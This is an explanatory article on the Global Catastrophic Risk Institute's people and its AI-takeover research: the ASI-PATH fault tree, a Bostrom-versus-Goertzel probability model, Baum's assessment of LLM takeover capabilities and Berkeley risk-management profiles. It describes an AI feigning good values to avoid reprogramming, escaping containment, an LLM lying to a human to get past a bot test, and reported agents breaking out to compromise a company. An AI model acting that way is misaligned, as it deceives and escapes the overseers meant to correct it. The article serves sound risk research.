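# The people of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and their work on AI

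## The institute, its staff and its collaborators

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small American think tank that Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded in 2011. It studies global catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an event that would severely harm or destroy human civilization worldwide. Examples include nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid collisions, extreme climate change and AI that takes control away from people. GCRI is nonprofit and nonpartisan. According to its old website, gcrinstitute.org, it is a project of Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, a public charity that sponsors it. GCRI is phasing out that site and now publishes at gcri.org.

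GCRI has worked on AI for most of its history, and for much of that time the AI that worried its founders did not exist. They wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is capable across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which greatly exceeds human intelligence. GCRI later also studied large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. LLMs learn from large amounts of text and produce text in response to prompts. In 2024, Baum published an analysis of whether LLMs could take over the world.

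### Two founders and one big study

Baum took undergraduate degrees in optics and applied mathematics and a master's in electrical engineering, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), and then a doctorate in geography at Pennsylvania State University, which he finished in 2012. His dissertation was about discounting in climate policy, or how much less a cost should count when it falls far away or far in the future. He met Barrett, a risk analyst, in December 2011 at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, where Barrett was giving a talk on how to model terrorists' choices when planning defenses against them. The society is the main professional society for people who estimate how likely harms are, how bad they would be and what would reduce them.

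That background set GCRI apart from similar institutes. In a question session on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want to do as much good as they can with their money or careers, Baum (2015) said GCRI's core skill was risk analysis, while the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was more philosophical. He said that, roughly, the Oxford institute developed the fundamental theory and GCRI made the ideas more applied, but he added that this was a simplification.

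Baum and Barrett also wanted to study the catastrophes together, in what they called an integrated assessment. It would cover all the risks in order to answer questions about the total risk and the opportunities to reduce it.

One reason for doing this is that the risks affect each other. Baum gives the example of nuclear power, which helps with climate change but can make nuclear weapons easier to acquire, as in the long dispute over Iran's program. Nuclear explosives might deflect an asteroid, but preparing them might worsen relations between nuclear powers. In a 2013 paper, Baum and two colleagues examined a more serious case, in which a society cools the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere until a war or pandemic causes the society to collapse. The spraying stops, and the warming returns while the survivors are still coping with the first disaster. Someone who studied only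 climate change or only war could easily miss this danger.

The other reason is to help donors and governments with limited money decide where it would do the most good. GCRI wrote in its plans for 2019 that it worked across risks to find this out without sweeping assumptions about the answer, though it admitted that it could cover only some of the risks. Around the end of 2021, after a decade of work, Baum said that he had no clear ranking of the risks, and that how tractable each one was depended a lot on who was asking. That may well be true, but a donor might have hoped for a clearer answer.

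### The staff

Baum has been GCRI's executive director since its founding. He also edits for the journals *AI & Society* and *Science and Engineering Ethics*, and runs GCRI's yearly advising program for people who want to enter the field. Baum writes in *Bio* that the program has helped more than 300 people over seven years.

Barrett was GCRI's director of research from 2011 until late 2024. He then became a senior technical advisor at the National Risk Management Center, part of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA is the part of the US Department of Homeland Security that protects computer networks and essential services. Barrett could not stay on as director of research while holding the government job, so he became a senior advisor to GCRI.

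Barrett's work since then is harder to trace. His other base was the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, where he worked on standards for managing AI risk. Tech Policy Press' *Anthony M. Barrett* page still describes him as a visiting scholar there, though the wording predates his CISA job. He is one of eight authors of version 1.1 of Berkeley's guidance on general-purpose AI, according to CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) names six authors for the center's February 2026 guidance on AI agents, and he is not among them. His absence from one document is weak evidence, though it would fit with a full-time government post.

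Robert de Neufville, one of the other three members of staff, specializes in forecasting. He interviewed Baum on the NonProphets podcast in 2016. By March 2018 he, Baum and Barrett had written a model of the probability of nuclear war, covering 14 scenarios and 60 historical incidents. GCRI's *Speaking Engagements* lists a 2019 workshop he led with Baum on predicting the future "a little more accurately", and a 2020 interview he gave on superforecasting, the practice of making unusually accurate probability estimates about world events. His main AI paper, on collective action, came out in 2021.

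McKenna Fitzgerald gave talks for GCRI from at least September 2020, when the topic was working in a think tank, until at least August 2022. Fitzgerald was also the lead author of GCRI's 2020 survey of AGI projects. Andrea Owe, who works on environmental ethics and the moral standing of nonhumans, gave talks for GCRI from May 2021 to August 2022. A paper by Baum and Owe on the value of diversity appeared in 2024. They may have continued working together, the paper may have taken a long time to publish, or quite possibly both. By the end of 2024, neither Fitzgerald nor Owe was on the core team.

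### The collaborators

Much of GCRI's AI work has involved people from outside its staff. In 2021, Peter Cihon and Jonas Schuett wrote with Baum about how companies should govern AI and about certification. Schuett was then at the Legal Priorities Project, a research group on law and long-term risks. Roman Yampolskiy was on the team for a 2015 grant to study safe ways of developing ASI, and in 2017 he published a paper with Baum and Barrett on why experts disagree about the danger.

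Gary Ackerman and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh are advisers to GCRI. GCRI's team page, from 2023 or later, lists Ackerman as an associate professor in the college of emergency preparedness and homeland security at the University at Albany. He had earlier run a division on unconventional weapons at a national center for terrorism research, and in 2015 Baum was counting on him to fill GCRI's gap in biosecurity. He eventually did, as lead author of a 2024 GCRI survey of 168 experts on the origin of COVID-19. He also co-wrote a chapter on what AI policy can learn from other global risks. The same page lists Ó hÉigeartaigh as executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. He advises GCRI on how to run a research institute, and Baum has sat on the Cambridge centre's advisory board since 2023.

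### Size and money

GCRI has never been large. The first donation in Baum's records was $8,400, from a group called Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens. In 2015 Baum was the only full-time employee, with some part-time help and many volunteers, and the institute had no office. Its early grants included four from the Department of Homeland Security, worth $185,000 in total. Three concerned catastrophic risks from emerging technologies, and the fourth failures of computer authentication.

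After that, money for AI carried much of the load. These are the grants for AI work that Baum lists:

| Year | Amount | Funder | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $100,000 | Future of Life Institute, with money from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy | Safe development of ASI |
| 2017 | $15,000 | Gordon R. Irlam Charitable Foundation | Geopolitics of AI |
| 2018 | $60,000 | Irlam foundation | Interviews on AGI projects |
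| 2018 | $250,000 | Irlam foundation | AI projects in 2019 |
| 2019 | $250,000 | Irlam foundation | AI projects in 2020 |
| 2021 | $200,000 | Irlam foundation | AI projects in 2021 |
| 2022 | $200,000 | Irlam foundation | AI projects in 2022 |

One foundation supplied $975,000 of the $1,075,000. GCRI's other large supporter, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave for general purposes. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn makes many of his grants through the fund, which had given GCRI nearly $450,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute* page. GCRI therefore depended on a couple of donors, a precarious basis for employing people.

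Baum writes in GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) that the team peaked at five people in 2021–2022. He doesn't name them, but the number matches Baum, Barrett, de Neufville, Owe and Fitzgerald. When Barrett left, Baum became the only member of the core team. He says that GCRI faced a "siloed environment", in which people wanted targeted work on particular risks and were less interested in an agenda that cut across them. But he takes full responsibility for the team's size, without saying what mistakes he made, and writes that he spent much of that year on things he should have done long before. GCRI considered disbanding but decided to continue because it thought somebody independent still needed to look at all the risks together, since work on one can make another worse.

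The grants lend some support to the complaint about silos. The biggest awards had AI in their titles, and the team shrank while LLMs were making AI risk a public concern, so a lack of interest in the topic can hardly explain the decline. Baum's list, which runs to May 2025, shows only one award after 2022, $53,000 from Tallinn in 2024. Baum notes that the list omits some funds, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

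Baum's biography and publications for 2026 mention no new core member. GCRI has continued largely as an outlet for his writing, with outside experts joining for particular projects. In *Publications*, Baum lists eleven of GCRI's first sixteen numbered commentaries of 2026 as his own. There was also a symposium on world peace in March and a report in August on militaries and catastrophic risk, which Baum wrote with four colleagues.

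### Baum's turn to democracy

Since April 2025, much of that writing has been for a series on democracy and global catastrophic risk. Baum had touched on the subject in a 2011 article on American democracy and climate change, but the self-criticism is new.

In a message on his website for the 250th birthday of the United States, Baum (2026) describes the Trump administration that followed the 2024 election as a major problem, but he traces much of the trouble back to around the 1970s. He argues that American political culture then began to grow more individualistic and more accepting of inequality, and that people took less part in civic life and became less supportive of government solutions. In his view, these changes weakened democracy and made problems that need a collective answer harder to deal with.

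He then turns to his own profession, in which risk experts mostly give politically neutral analysis directly to government officials. He thinks the analysis is often valuable, but that the arrangement cuts ordinary citizens out and that no one has built up the political strength to push back when officials go wrong. He writes that his own career has "in some respects, contributed to the decline of democracy".

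His "big advice" in 2015 was very different. He told people to get involved in decision processes as much as possible by getting to know the people who make the decisions, listening to them, and finding changes they could agree to. He said anyone worried about AI should meet AI researchers and funders. He was proudest of GCRI's access to Washington think tanks and the United Nations, where much of the best work happened in private conversations. An intermediate stage came in January 2023, when Baum reported in *Updates* that GCRI was shifting toward "public scholarship", which meant contributing to public debate as well as to policy.

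As a remedy, Baum now proposes that experts help organize citizens. Organized citizens can elect better politicians, press them to vote for better policies, and build civic groups that help carry those policies out. Organizing also shifts power away from insiders, which Baum considers good in itself. He gives three examples. In the 1980s, Americans across the country campaigned for nuclear arms control and better relations with the Soviet Union, which he believes helped end the Cold War and may even have prevented a large nuclear war. In the 2010s, climate policy advocates fell short with a narrow insider strategy and succeeded once they had engaged the grassroots. In 2026, public opposition to data centers was changing policy and hurting AI companies' business models, which he welcomes.

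One of Baum's own examples supports a serious objection to his argument. He cites opposition to nuclear power as harmful citizen advocacy, based on misperceptions about the risks of different energy sources. Yet that movement did more or less what he recommends. People organized and pressured officials, and in Germany they got the reactors closed. If a mass movement can be that effective and still misjudge a technology that has been running for decades, it could surely misjudge AI takeover, which nobody has ever seen and experts disagree about. Baum replies that the outcome depends on what citizens fight for, and that technical expertise can inform this. That is a reasonable reply, but it puts the experts back near the start of the process, with a different audience, and it is not obvious who corrects the movement when it stops listening to them.

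Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, suggest an approach that depends much less on mobilizing people. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use, implies that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes, and that the case does not depend on asking the present generation to make extreme sacrifices for the distant future. Officials can read such an analysis and do nothing, which is the weakness Baum worries about. Climate policy is probably his best evidence, because American advocates tried both approaches within about a decade. But it is a single case, and clean energy was getting much cheaper over the same years, which would have helped either strategy.

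## How Baum and Barrett analyzed the risk of AI takeover

There are no past AI takeovers from which to estimate how often one happens. Engineers have a similar problem with the worst accidents at nuclear power plants, and Baum and Barrett adopted one of the engineers' tools, the fault tree.

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks an unwanted event into the combinations of earlier events that could cause it. The unwanted event, or top event, sits at the top, and logical gates connect it to its possible causes below. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. For example, a deadly house fire might need a fire to start AND the alarm to fail, and the fire could start in the kitchen OR in the wiring. Baum, Barrett and a colleague had used the method in 2013 to study how the United States and Russia might inadvertently start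 a nuclear war.

### The ASI-PATH model

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016, published in a journal in 2017), Barrett and Baum drew such a tree for ASI and named it ASI-PATH. It covers one kind of scenario, in which people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware. Each improvement makes the AI better at making further improvements, a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement. This "takeoff" ends in an ASI with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world completely.

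The top event is that the ASI uses this advantage to cause a major global catastrophe. Losing control to the ASI does not count as a catastrophe by itself. Barrett and Baum acknowledged that this definition was contestable and adopted it only as a starting point. The choice matters because many people would count a permanent loss of control as a catastrophe.

Six conditions must all hold for the top event to happen:

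| Condition | Routes to it | Interventions in the model |
|---|---|---|
| ASI through takeoff is possible | None given | None |
| Someone builds a seed AI | A new design, a copy of a whole human brain, or something else | Boards that review risky research |
| Containment fails | A fast or slow takeoff that nobody stops; an ASI that has no containment or escapes it | Review boards, enhanced human abilities, confinement, other AIs as enforcers |
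| Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | No attempt, a wrong theory, a faulty implementation, an adversary, or something else | Research on safety |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | None given | None |
| Nothing deters the ASI | None given | None |

The first three conditions produce an ASI with a decisive advantage, and the other three make it dangerous. Preventing any one of the six blocks the catastrophe.

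Some routes have their own requirements. To copy a brain, for instance, researchers would have to scan it, convert the scan into digital form and run the result, so an AND gate joins these three steps. New designs come in several kinds, including an AGI and a specialized AI that is good at AI research but worse than people at most other things. Barrett and Baum drew a separate arrow from the review boards to each kind, because a board might easily stop a large dedicated project but have little effect on an AI that emerges from existing networks.

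The choice between an AND gate and an OR gate can matter more than the probabilities entered into the model. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail "or" if the containment of the finished ASI fails, but then restate this as both failing. The second version makes more sense, because either barrier could stop the ASI if it held. If each barrier fails half the time, independently of the other, an AND gate gives a 25% chance that containment fails and an OR gate gives 75%.

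Barrett and Baum were more careful about goals, where they did not know which gate was right. Safe goals may be useless if they change as the AI improves itself, in which case developers need goals that are both safe and stable. But an AI that stays open to correction during takeoff might not need safe goals at the start. They marked these gates "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each possibility its own probability. This is perhaps the most useful part of the model, since it gives researchers a specific question whose answer would change the risk.

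### What the arithmetic does

ASI-PATH contains no probabilities, but an example with invented numbers shows how they would work. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone builds a seed AI of a new design and, independently, a 20% chance that someone builds one by copying a brain. The chance that neither happens is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the chance of at least one seed AI is 0.6. Suppose also that containment fails with probability 0.3 and that human attempts at safe goals fail with probability 0.5. If the other three conditions are certain, the probability of catastrophe is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.09, or 9%.

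A confinement method that halves the chance of containment failure also halves the total risk, to 4.5%. Halving the chance of a brain copy lowers the total only to 8.25%, because a seed AI could still arise by the other route.

This calculation assumes the failures are independent, which they probably would not be. Suppose developers are in a race half the time. In a race they cut corners, so containment fails with probability 0.5 and goal safety with probability 0.9. Without a race, each fails with probability 0.1. The average probabilities are still 0.3 and 0.5, but the failures now tend to happen together. The probability of both is 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.9) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.23, compared with 0.15 if they were independent. The risk of catastrophe rises from 9% to almost 14%.

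With the same averages, the risk could be as low as zero, if the two failures never coincided, or as high as 18%, if containment failed only when goal safety had failed too. An analyst can still multiply down the tree, but each number has to be the probability of a failure given that the earlier ones have already happened. In the race example, goal safety fails about 77% of the time when containment has failed, so the analyst should use 77% instead of 50%.

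### Bostrom against Goertzel

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (2017), Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy put numbers into the tree to find out where two experts, Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, disagreed. Bostrom had made the case for worrying about ASI in a 2014 book. Goertzel, an AGI researcher, shared some of this worry but disputed Bostrom's main arguments.

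Bostrom and Goertzel disagreed about whether people would notice that an AI had bad values. Bostrom feared a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI behaves well because it has worked out that people would otherwise reprogram it, then attacks once it is strong enough. Goertzel thought that an AI of middling intelligence would find it too hard to keep up the deception and would reveal its bad values before it was strong enough to attack. Baum and his co-authors named this the "sordid stumble". The disagreement matters because people can contain an AI more easily if they catch it early.

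The two also differed over how hard it would be to give an AI good values. Bostrom pointed out that it is easier to program an AI to count grains of sand than to give it anything like human values. Goertzel replied that AIs were getting better at learning complicated things, which might include human values. Finally, Bostrom expected an AI to protect whatever goals it had, since a future self with other goals would not pursue the present ones. Goertzel suggested that nearly all superintelligent minds might converge on the same values, though he did not claim that people would like them.

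Each disagreement corresponds to one condition in the tree. The authors estimated what each man's argument implied and then how much weight they themselves gave to Bostrom, with the rest going to Goertzel:

| Condition | Probability on Bostrom's view | Probability on Goertzel's view | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
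| The AI fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If the other three conditions are assumed to be certain, Bostrom's arguments give a 51% probability of catastrophe and Goertzel's give 10%. The weighted mixture gives about 25%.

The 25% is not much use as a forecast. Baum and colleagues said that they had put little effort into the estimates, that some could be wrong by orders of magnitude, and that treating the creation of a seed AI as certain probably made the total too high. Both experts could also be wrong, in which case the probability could be almost anything. The breakdown of the gap between the two experts is more interesting. The estimates for them differ by a factor of only 1.2 on containment, compared with 2.25 on human efforts to make the AI's goals safe and 1.9 on the AI's own efforts. On these estimates, the treacherous turn, probably Bostrom's most famous idea,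 explains the least of the gap. This is partly because Baum and colleagues judged that spotting bad values was only one part of containment and allowed a difference of just ten percentage points.

Baum and Barrett also used the tree to consider how tightly to confine an AI. Isolating it makes escape harder but may also keep it from learning what people value. Bostrom favored isolation and Goertzel favored openness, each focusing on a different branch of the tree. Baum and Barrett did not settle the matter, but they suggested putting a large record of human decisions and ethical thinking inside the confinement, so that an isolated AI might still learn human values.

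### Whether to put a number on it

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 claims about the chances of human extinction or the collapse of civilization. They graded the methods used to estimate those chances on rigor, handling of uncertainty, ease of use for small research groups, and usefulness for policy. Fault trees got a low grade for handling uncertainty and medium grades for the rest.

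Beard and his co-authors preferred Bayesian networks for their rigor and their handling of uncertainty. In these diagrams, each event has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes, so a network can directly represent something like the race between developers. But someone has to fill in all the tables, and when evidence is scarce the result depends heavily on the modeler's prior beliefs. ASI-PATH already partly resembled a Bayesian network, because the arrows for its interventions came from influence diagrams, which are Bayesian networks with decisions added.

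Baum replied the same year in the journal *Futures*. He praised the review but argued that methods that give better results are generally harder to use. He also split the probability into the chance of an initial event, such as a nuclear war, and the chance that the event would be severe enough to bring down civilization. The second part depends on how well the survivors cope, which calls for a different kind of research. Baum also questioned how often anyone needs the final number, arguing that an analysis should help somebody make a decision and that many decisions do not depend on the exact probability.

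Replying in *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted that there was a trade-off between rigor and ease of use, but thought researchers were doing so badly that they could easily improve on both. For example, their original review noted that a few hours of training with free tools can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, but hardly anyone who had published an estimate reported having done such training. They also objected that terms such as "existential catastrophe" can carry value judgments, which makes it less clear what an estimated probability refers to.

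The exchange was friendly, and Beard and his co-authors seem to be right about the trade-off, since easy improvements were available. The two sides differ more deeply over experts. Beard and his co-authors recommended wider use of structured methods for pooling expert opinion. Baum later warned that for some questions, including the probability that LLMs will take over, there may be no experts. Pooling guesses would not help much then, and Beard and his co-authors concede that nobody can test forecasters on catastrophes that have never happened. But they are right that governments have to set priorities between risks, which seems hard to do without at least rough comparisons. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) looks for a solution in tools that express uncertainty about AI catastrophe without probabilities.

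### The seven characteristics

In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Baum (2024) compared what an AI might need for a takeover with what existing LLMs could do, but gave no numbers. A takeover catastrophe is an event in which AI systems gain control of the world and use it in a way that causes catastrophe. The definition covers both the sudden rise of a single system, as in ASI-PATH, and a slower process in which people hand over more and more of the economy to many AI systems until they can no longer take it back.

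Baum drew the list of characteristics mainly from Bostrom's book and warned that they might be neither necessary nor sufficient:

| Characteristic | What the AI could do | LLMs at the time |
|---|---|---|
| C1, intelligence amplification | Increase its own cognitive abilities | Produced training data that improved them in narrow areas |
| C2, strategizing | Plan toward distant goals against intelligent opponents | Did badly even on simple planning tasks |
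| C3, social manipulation | Get people and institutions to help it, knowingly or not | Could deceive, but often made things up or missed the point |
| C4, hacking | Exploit security flaws in pursuit of its goals | Served as tools for human hackers |
| C5, technology research | Create technologies to thwart people | Helped human scientists, with frequent errors |
| C6, economic productivity | Earn resources, or automate the economy until it no longer needs people | Helped workers, but lost their makers money |
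| C7, dangerous goals | Pursue goals that would lead to a takeover catastrophe | Unclear |

He combined them in a formula:

R = P_T(C1...C6) × P_K(C7)

R is the risk of takeover catastrophe from a particular AI system or group of systems. P_T is the probability that they can take over, which depends on the six capabilities. P_K is the probability that a takeover catastrophe follows if they can, which depends on their goals. Baum did not multiply the six capabilities together, because having one can make it easier to gain another. For example, an AI that can manipulate people can trick them into giving away passwords, and one that earns money can buy computing power.

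Baum concluded that the LLMs of the time fell well short and that P_T was low, perhaps very low. He gave most weight to strategizing, since it is hard to imagine a takeover without it. When researchers asked GPT-4 for sentences that still made sense with the words in reverse order, it produced "Survive to both need we". LLMs did better at manipulation. To get a human worker to solve a test meant to keep out bots, one told the worker that it had a vision impairment. Still, Baum would not put P_T at zero, because LLMs might have undiscovered abilities or be hiding some, and nobody knows exactly what a takeover requires.

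Goals were harder to assess. An LLM's basic task is to pick the next piece of text, and in principle it could do that better if it controlled all the world's computers. Baum considered the more hopeful possibility that an LLM only matches patterns and has no notion of a world to conquer. But such an LLM probably could not take over anyway, and one that did understand the world might well have dangerous goals. Baum's website summarizes the paper as finding that LLMs fell short on all seven characteristics, which is more reassuring than the paper itself, because the paper leaves the question of goals open.

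Baum was less confident about future models. Experts disagreed about whether making LLMs bigger would be enough to produce very advanced AI, and he leaned toward thinking that the underlying technology had fundamental limits. He thought the greater danger might come from systems that combine an LLM with other software to make up for its weaknesses.

He advised watching for increases in the seven characteristics and being ready to act before a takeover, since it would be too late afterwards. Strong warning signs could justify halting further development. Until they appeared, he opposed extreme measures such as the worldwide moratorium proposed by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which would be enforced by airstrikes on rogue data centers if necessary. Attacking a nuclear power's data centers could start a nuclear war, which would also be a global catastrophe.

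### The warning signs in 2026

Two years later, the clearest change was in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from 10% in early 2024, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that only the most skilled people could beat it at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026).

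Baum had been calm about hacking mainly because people were using LLMs as tools and LLMs were not breaking out of restrictions on their own. According to LawAI (2026), a research institute on law and AI, that changed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a closed environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Breaking into one company is still very far from taking over the world. In *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport takes the attack as a sign of more "cyber mayhem" to come but does not expect a catastrophe.

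Baum had come close to naming a threshold for intelligence amplification when he wrote that it would be a much bigger concern if existing LLMs were doing most of the work at the cutting edge of LLM research. In 2024, progress came from large industrial research programs and their enormous spending on computing power. Outsiders have to rely largely on the companies to learn how much that has changed.

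The studies that Baum cited in 2024 already showed LLMs getting better at manipulation. In one, LLMs played a game in which one player secretly kills the others, who try to identify the killer, and the more advanced models did better. Baum pointed out that a game is far simpler than real social life.

Even so, such results weaken one argument from the 2017 paper. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy gave 90% weight to Goertzel's view of the treacherous turn partly because AIs at the time were far from able to outwit people with lies. Goertzel could still be right that an AI with bad values would reveal them before it could deceive people about them, but nobody can now assume that AIs are poor liars.

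Baum has revisited the risk in three commentaries. In *Parsing AI risk in early 2025*, published that April, he noted how sharply experts disagreed and gave a reason for his own skepticism, the theory that LLMs are "bags of heuristics", or huge collections of rules of thumb without a coherent understanding of the world. Such a system could do well on familiar problems but fail on a long, unfamiliar one such as conquering the planet. Even if LLMs do work this way, they may be more dangerous than the theory implies, because a large enough collection of rules might be able to do a great deal, and the hacking results suggest that it already can.

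His April 2026 commentary, *AI risk and strategy, early 2026*, reported mixed progress over the previous year and set out a strategy for a difficult political situation in the United States. In July he discussed the recent security incidents and the American policy response in *Reflections on mid-2026 AI-cyber risk and governance*. Overall, he thought that summer that an imminent takeover was unlikely, with "some worrying uncertainty". He gives no probability in the summary on his website.

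His advice to watch for warning signs has held up better than his finding that LLMs fell well short, but he never said how large a change should lead to a halt or who should measure it. OpenAI has since proposed that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation measure recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the company's plan reads as a list of obligations, even though many of them have prerequisites.

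## Barrett's risk-management standards at Berkeley

Companies that take Baum's warning signs seriously still have to decide who should look for them, how often, and what to do if they find one. Barrett helped write guidance on such questions at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. The Berkeley documents are for people training models to meet a launch date, whereas the fault tree in ASI-PATH was a tool for thinking about how a catastrophe might come about.

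Barrett did this work at Berkeley rather than at GCRI. *Future Proof?*, the slides for a talk (Barrett, 2023), lists him as a visiting scholar at the center and a senior policy analyst at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The work's links to GCRI were mostly personal. Baum, Cihon and Schuett were among the many people who commented on drafts, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of GCRI's main supporters, helped pay for the later documents.

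### The NIST framework and its gap

A voluntary standard describes good practice that no law requires anyone to follow. Companies can use it instead of inventing their own procedures, and customers and auditors can compare a company's practices with it. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is guidance of this kind. Version 1.0 came out in January 2023.

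The framework sorts the work into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. For example, a hospital might want software to look for tumors in X-rays. Under Govern, it would decide who is responsible for the software and who may switch it off. Under Map, it would work out what could go wrong, such as the software missing tumors in patients unlike the ones it learned from. Under Measure, it would test how often that happens. Under Manage, it would decide whether to fix the problem, have a doctor check every scan, or do without the software. Each function has numbered subdivisions, such as Map 1.1, which covers the AI system's purposes and the settings where it will be used.

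The hospital can do all this because it knows what the software is for, but the developer of a general-purpose AI model cannot list its uses in advance. General-purpose models, which include the foundation models on which other companies build their products, can be put to many different uses. The same model may write advertisements, answer medical questions and produce computer code. A flaw in it can also show up in all the products built on it at once. Large models sometimes turn out to have abilities that nobody planned or noticed during training.

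The usual way to fill a gap like this is with a profile, a document that adapts a general framework to one kind of technology or use. NIST writes profiles, but outsiders can too.

### From the 2022 guidance to the first profile

Barrett and three Berkeley colleagues, Dan Hendrycks, Jessica Newman and Brandie Nonnecke, started work before NIST had finished the framework. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), they drafted text on catastrophic risks that NIST could paste in, because they assumed NIST might not have the resources to write it.

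They required each piece of guidance to be small, clear, compatible with existing standards, free of unreasonable costs, and likely to stay usable for ten years. They put anything that failed these conditions on a list for later. The conditions made the guidance easier for NIST and industry to accept, but also favored modest advice.

Much of the guidance came from computer security. Security engineers list a system's "misuse cases", the ways an attacker or a careless user could do harm with it, alongside its intended uses. Barrett and colleagues applied this to AI. They recommended that security staff help identify misuses and that marketing and sales staff help think of other beneficial uses, since a harmless product can become risky when customers use it in a more sensitive setting. They also recommended that the team repeat the exercise at every major stage of the AI system's life and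 at least once a year. To rate how bad an outcome would be, Barrett and colleagues took a scale that NIST already used for information security and added factors that could make the harm catastrophic for society.

They also proposed and then wrote a profile for general-purpose AI. Evan Murphy and Krystal Jackson joined the original four for version 1.0, which the center published in 2023. According to Barrett, more than 70 people gave input, and the team held several workshops and released two full drafts for comment.

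The team also applied the draft to four models that were already public: GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. For the next version, they repeated the test on newer models and published it as a separate document. Such tests can reveal instructions that are vague or impossible to apply, but they cannot show that the profile would have changed a company's decision, because the companies had already made their decisions. Outsiders also see only part of what a developer did. For Grok-1, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, the team could tell that the company had offered limited access before letting people download the model, but they did not know what safety tests it had run in between.

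In 2024 Barrett, Jackson, Murphy, Newman and Nada Madkour wrote *Benchmark Early and Red Team Often*, a paper on dual-use hazards, the danger that a model with legitimate uses will also help someone prepare an attack. The title refers to two ways of checking for this. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and a red team is a group of people who try to get dangerous behavior out of a model. Benchmarks are cheap enough to run repeatedly during development, but public ones have to leave out the most sensitive details. Expert red teams can work with those details in private, but they cost much more. It therefore makes sense to use both, and to examine a model more closely when its benchmark scores are worrying.

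### Version 1.1

In January 2025, Barrett, Newman and colleagues published an update to the profile, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, shortly after Barrett had left GCRI's core team for his government post. Madkour and Deepika Raman joined as authors.

They wrote mainly for the few developers of the largest and most advanced models, including those who let anyone download their models and those who never intend to release one. Unreleased models matter because they can do harm inside the company that built them, as the takeoff in ASI-PATH would. Companies that build products on someone else's model have less to do, and makers of small, single-purpose systems can ignore the profile.

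The full guidance runs to dozens of pages of tables, but Barrett and colleagues picked out nine steps as the minimum:

| Function | Minimum steps |
|---|---|
| Govern | Take on the risk tasks that your organization is best placed to do; report risks inside and outside the organization |
| Map | Set limits on unacceptable risk; identify foreseeable uses and misuses; identify whether the model could cause severe or catastrophic harm |
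| Measure | Use red teams to look for dangerous abilities and weaknesses; keep track of important risks even if nobody can measure them yet |
| Manage | Put safeguards in place throughout the model's life; go back over all the other steps before each major decision to proceed |

The Govern step on tasks addresses unknown uses by dividing the work between the original developer and the companies that build on its model. The developer has the training data and the model, so it tests for dangerous abilities and passes on what it learns. A company that turns the model into a medical chatbot knows about the patients, so it handles the medical risks and reports serious faults to the developer. Without such a rule, each could assume the other was doing the work.

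The limits on risk are the most important part and the hardest to write. Under NIST's framework, when catastrophic risks are present, work on the system and its release "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". Taken literally, this could stop all work on advanced models, since nobody can rule out catastrophe completely. Barrett and colleagues made the rule more practical by limiting it to risks with a "substantial probability" of severe or catastrophic outcomes that the developer has not adequately reduced. A limit can be a number or a description, and it should reflect what society finds unacceptable as well as what the company can tolerate. For models that may have unknown abilities, they suggested leaving a margin of safety, as engineers do in other fields.

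One of their examples concerns AI agents, which take actions in pursuit of a goal. A company should not develop or deploy an agent that is capable enough to cause physical or psychological harm if there is also a substantial chance that it will not follow human intentions and nobody can adequately prevent or detect this. A fault tree would join these conditions with an AND gate, because the rule applies only when all of them hold. The rule therefore allows a capable agent that reliably does what people want, as well as an unreliable one that is too weak to hurt anybody.

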